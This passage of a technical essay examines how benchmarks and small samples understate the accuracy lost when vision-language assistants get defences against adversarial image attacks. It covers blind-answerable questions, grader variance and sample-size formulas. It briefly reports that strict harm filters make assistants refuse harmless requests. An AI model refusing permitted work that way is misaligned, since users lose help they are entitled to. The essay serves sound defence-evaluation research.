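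POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a picture, has a similar weakness. Su and colleagues used its 9,000 image-question pairs to measure how SmoothGuard's noise affects performance, plotting each score as a percentage of the undefended assistant's. LLaVA-1.5 fell slightly below 100%, while Qwen2.5-VL rose above it on accuracy, precision and recall. In a separate trial with Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy peaked at noise levels between 0.1 and 0.2 and declined above 0.3.

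These results are compatible with a serious loss of detail. SmoothGuard's noise can hide small, faint marks, but POPE's questions are about objects like chairs and dogs, so its scores might not reflect that loss.

Noise adds no information about a picture, so Qwen2.5-VL's improvement needs another explanation. Voting among ten answers may have corrected occasional mistakes. A fairer control would also sample ten answers from the undefended assistant, using the unaltered image, and take a vote among them.

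Yes-or-no questions also conceal part of any loss through guessing. If a defence hides the relevant detail in a share s of the images, and the assistant then guesses among k options,

fall in score = s · (1 − 1/k)

If the assistant can no longer see the answer in 4% of the images, its score falls by 2 points on yes-or-no questions, 3 points on questions with four options, and nearly 4 points on open-ended questions.

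Malik and colleagues' adversarially trained assistant scored only 2% below the undefended one on POPE but 15% below it on TextVQA, so measuring only POPE would have missed most of the harm to reading. POPE can still detect large losses, such as the 9 points that FARE lost.

### Questions that do not need the image

An assistant can answer many image questions from the text alone, because the question gives the answer away or needs only general knowledge. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives "What is the capital of Nebraska?" as an example of a general-knowledge question. It also reports signs that some models had memorised test questions during training.

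The paper compared assistants' scores with and without the images. The table shows its results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The last column is a simple estimate of how far the score would fall if a defence removed a fifth of the benefit the assistant gets from the images.

| Benchmark | With image (%) | Without image (%) | Difference (points) | Fall if a fifth is lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
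| MathVista | 23.6 | 20.3 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| MMMU | 34.4 | 29.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| ScienceQA | 68.7 | 64.1 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| AI2D | 55.6 | 48.7 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| SEED | 65.6 | 37.5 | 28.1 | 5.6 |
| MMBench | 65.0 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 9.1 |

On the first three benchmarks, LLaVA would lose less than 5 points if it were given no images at all. A developer could truthfully report that a defence lowered the MMMU score by less than a point, even if the defence had removed a fifth of the points the assistant gained from the images.

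The table also casts doubt on some reported gains. TBOP raised a newer LLaVA's ScienceQA score by 5.9 points, more than LLaVA-1.5 gained from seeing the images at all. Much of that increase probably came from something other than better perception.

Stronger models haven't solved this problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. In the most extreme case, a test set of questions about chest X-rays, a small language model trained only on the text of similar questions beat every leading multimodal model, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

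Other papers also report that models can answer many benchmark questions correctly without the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU without images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o reached 52.3% without images on the multiple-choice part of MMMU.

That paper also found patterns in the answers of some benchmarks that generate their questions from templates. After training on the text of CV-Bench, a test of visual skills, a language model with no access to the images scored 13.1 points higher on questions held out of training. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, the gain was 17.9 points. A defence that fine-tunes the assistant on similar questions could therefore teach it shortcuts that raise its score while its vision gets worse.

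Some benchmarks do depend heavily on their images. On *KMMMU* (2026), a test of expert knowledge in Korean, removing the images cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 45.2% to 20.4% and GPT-5 Mini's from 21.3% to 9.8%.

A developer can also select questions one at a time. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, estimate how likely a typical model is to answer each question with the image alone, the text alone, both or neither. One of their measures is

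extra benefit of combining = P(both) − max(P(image alone), P(text alone))

where P is the chance of a correct answer. A question that models get right 80% of the time with both, 30% with the text alone and 25% with the image alone scores 0.5. If the text alone gives 78%, it scores only 0.02 and is nearly useless for measuring a loss of vision.

Models' responses alone can mislead, because a model that reads charts badly may fail a chart question even when it has the chart. The method therefore combines the responses with a separate estimate of how much relevant information the image and the text contain. On 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, it matched people's labels better than earlier methods did.

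### Weak readers and automatic graders

An assistant that already scores low on fine perception can lose only a few points. In Yu and colleagues' original MM-Vet tests, the smaller MiniGPT-4 scored 15.0 on reading text and LLaVA-7B scored 17.1. If a defence destroyed a fifth of MiniGPT-4's reading ability, its score would fall by 3 points. InternVL2 scored 71.9 on reading text in Wang, Zuo and colleagues' MM-Vet tests, so the same relative loss would lower its score by more than 14 points. FARE's results follow this pattern, with newer assistants losing about three times as many TextVQA points as LLaVA.

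Automatic grading adds further uncertainty. MM-Vet's questions are open-ended, so GPT-4 marks each reply from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. Its marks vary even at the setting that should make its output most repeatable, so Yu and colleagues grade every reply five times. The reported variation in the total score is 0.1 to 0.6 points for most models. This is less than the uncertainty from having only 218 questions, but it matters when a paper reports a loss of half a point.

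Scores from different papers may also come from different graders. Han and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for MM-Vet, so their scores aren't directly comparable with scores from GPT-4. For LLaVA-Bench, another set of open-ended questions, Su and colleagues used a language model to rate each reply relative to one written by GPT. They found only marginal changes under noise. Such a grader may give a long, fluent description nearly full marks even if it contains one wrong number, the sort of mistake that a loss of fine perception causes.

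### How many questions does it take?

Suppose the defended and undefended assistants answer the same n questions, and f is the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right. The measured loss is the share that goes from right to wrong minus the share that goes from wrong to right. If the true loss is close to zero,

standard error of the loss = √(f / n)

With f = 6% and n = 218, the standard error is about 1.7 points. A defence that truly lowers the score by 2 points would then produce a statistically significant loss only about a third of the time. Finding no significant loss in a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that the defence causes no loss.

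To show that a defence is nearly free, a developer has to rule out any loss larger than some margin m. The usual method is to calculate an upper limit for the loss and check that it is below m. If a defence that really costs m should pass no more than 5% of the time, and a defence that costs nothing should pass 80% of the time, the test needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · f / m²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% requirement and the 0.842 from the 80% requirement. For f = 6% and m = 1 point, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.06 / 0.0001, or about 3,700 questions. The next table solves the formula for m to show the smallest loss, in points, that a test of a given size can rule out.

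| Questions | 4% of answers change | 6% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 190 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 218 (MM-Vet) | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 3,700 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 9,000 (POPE) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The MM-Vet row is approximate because MM-Vet gives partial marks. POPE is large enough to give precise results, but it tests only whether models can recognize whether objects are present. *MM-Vet v2* (2024) increases the sample size by adding questions to the original set, but this doesn't address the choice of skills.

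These figures assume that the true loss is zero. If the true loss is half a point, ruling out a one-point loss takes four times as many questions, or nearly 15,000. The formula also treats the questions as independent. Three questions about one photograph provide less information than three about different photographs, so the 900 questions in the R-Adapt test are equivalent to fewer than 900 independent ones.

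Testing both assistants on the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If each assistant had 80% accuracy on its own random set, ruling out a one-point loss would take about 19,800 questions per assistant instead of 3,700. But most papers publish only each assistant's total score, and readers can't calculate f from those totals.

Random sampling of replies increases f. In the UniGuard tests, Oh and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much replies vary, to 0.9 for ordinary questions. At that setting, even the undefended assistant would change some answers between runs.

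### An audit with 98 questions

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences and shows how small samples affect the conclusions. It studies methods that, much like TBOP, subtract a direction from the assistant's internal vectors. The researchers tested five assistants at three layers each, for 15 combinations. They also tried a written instruction to ignore the image and, as a control, a random direction of the same size.

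The researchers measured usefulness with 98 MMBench questions about Chinese culture and then with 190 general questions in English. They concluded that only one method, which removes the average shift that an image causes, kept its loss at the "noise floor" in every family of assistants. Their noise floor was about 2 points for 98 questions and 1.4 points for 190, which is one standard error if 4% of answers change. A loss has to be about two and a half standard errors before a test can rule it out, so under the same assumption these tests could exclude only losses above 5.0 points with 98 questions and 3.6 points with 190.

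The method's average loss over all 15 combinations was 0.1 points on the Chinese questions. This average is less precise than it looks because every combination used the same 98 questions, so it is weak evidence of how the defence would do on different ones.

The controls show how unreliable small differences are. Subtracting a random direction from one layer of Pixtral-12B appeared to improve its score by 4.1 points on the Chinese questions, but by only 0.5 points on the English ones. Telling Qwen2-VL-2B to ignore the image lowered its score by 2 points on the Chinese questions and raised it by 3.2 on the English ones, even though that instruction can't have improved its ability to interpret images.

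The audit avoids the problem of questions that don't need images. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 68.9% on the English questions with the images and 33.2% without them, so a severe loss of vision would have been obvious. Yin and colleagues call multiple-choice accuracy a coarse measure and warn against relying on differences below the noise floor. Their attacker didn't adapt to the defence, so they may also have overestimated the protection it gives.

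### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would have separate sets of questions for reading text, counting, and finding small objects, plus a broad set for everything else. The text set should include scanned documents and charts as well as street signs, because a defence may leave an assistant able to read large letters but not decimal points. Before using any set, the developer should run the undefended assistant on it without the images, keeping the prompt unchanged, to see how many questions it can answer blind. Asadi and colleagues found that models score lower when told to guess than when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image, so telling the assistant to guess would lead the developer to underestimate how many it can answer.

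The undefended assistant should score well on each set, but not close to 100%. If it can barely read small print, the developer should use a stronger assistant.

Pairs of nearly identical images would make the test more sensitive. One invoice might show 4.50 and the other 450, and the assistant would get credit only for reading both correctly. An assistant that always supplied a decimal point would score zero. Guessing between the two readings would succeed on a quarter of the pairs, compared with half of the images if they were scored singly. The developer could vary the contrast and thickness of the marks to find where the defended assistant starts to fail.

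The developer should run each set at several resolutions, including the highest the assistant accepts. A defence may look harmless at 336 pixels only because the encoder already couldn't read the text it damages. Purification at 256 pixels, by contrast, can look much worse on a large scan than on a small photograph.

The undefended control needs the same architecture, image resolution, number of training steps and training data as the defended assistant, except that its data contains no attacks. If the defended assistant gets extra training on documents, the control must get it too, or the extra training will mask the loss. If the defence chooses answers by voting, the control should use voting too. For defences that involve training, the developer should also repeat the training several times, because the formula for n accounts for chance in which questions are chosen but not for chance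 differences between training runs.

The developer should decide how much loss to tolerate before seeing any results. A limit of 1 point might be reasonable for general questions, and 2 points for each fine skill. If 10% of answers change on the fine skills, testing against the 2-point limit takes about 1,550 questions per skill. With that many questions, a harmless defence would pass each test 80% of the time but all three only about half the time. An 80% chance of passing all three takes about 2,400 questions per skill.

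Suppose the general set has 3,700 questions, of which 115 go from right to wrong and 107 from wrong to right. The measured loss is 0.2 points and its upper limit is 0.9, so the defence passes. If the counts are 120 and 102 instead, the measured loss is only 0.5 points, but the upper limit is above 1.1, so the developer should report the result as inconclusive.

The test should also record whether each wrong answer is a misreading of the image, an admission that the assistant can't read it, or a refusal of a harmless request for safety reasons. Han and colleagues argue that as defences which check replies for harm get stricter, they suppress harmless requests. Testing the assistant on a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous would measure this. When a reading has a single right answer, a program can compare the text directly, without a grading model.

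Finally, the developer has to measure protection on the same system, at the same settings, under an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. Otherwise, a defence may appear to give strong protection with no loss of capability when it provides very little protection.

### When a coarse test is enough

This design is expensive, and most people ask about ordinary things in ordinary photographs, so developers have good reasons to use broad benchmarks. A broad average may reflect what a typical user would notice. A loss confined to faint detail could be acceptable for an assistant that describes holiday pictures, but not for one that checks invoices.

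Researchers can also use small tests to reject bad defences. Diffusion purification lowered LLaVA's A-OKVQA score by 41 points, and Immune halved its MM-Vet score. Losses that large can be detected with fewer than 3,700 questions. Shared benchmarks also let researchers compare new defences with old ones, which would be harder if everyone wrote their own questions.

A small loss may also be worth accepting even when it is real. Oh and colleagues argue that UniGuard's gain in robustness, which they put at 50–55%, significantly outweighs its loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Whether it does depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they cause. Let a be the share of requests that are attacks, g the fall in their success rate, l the loss of accuracy on other requests, and H how many times worse a successful attack is than an ordinary wrong answer. The defence is worth using if

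a · g · H > (1 − a) · l

UniGuard's optimised text cut the success rate of attacks by 56 points and lowered A-OKVQA accuracy by 0.2 points. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the defence is worthwhile as long as a successful attack is at least 3.5 times as bad as a wrong answer, which is easy to accept for seriously harmful replies. With the plain instruction, the measured loss was 4.8 points, so a successful attack would have to be about 86 times as bad as a wrong answer.

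The test could not precisely measure the loss on which the first threshold depends. If 6% of answers changed, the true loss on those 1,000 questions could plausibly be as large as 1.5 points, and a successful attack would then have to be about 27 times as bad as a wrong answer. An attacker who adapted to UniGuard would reduce g, which would raise the threshold further.
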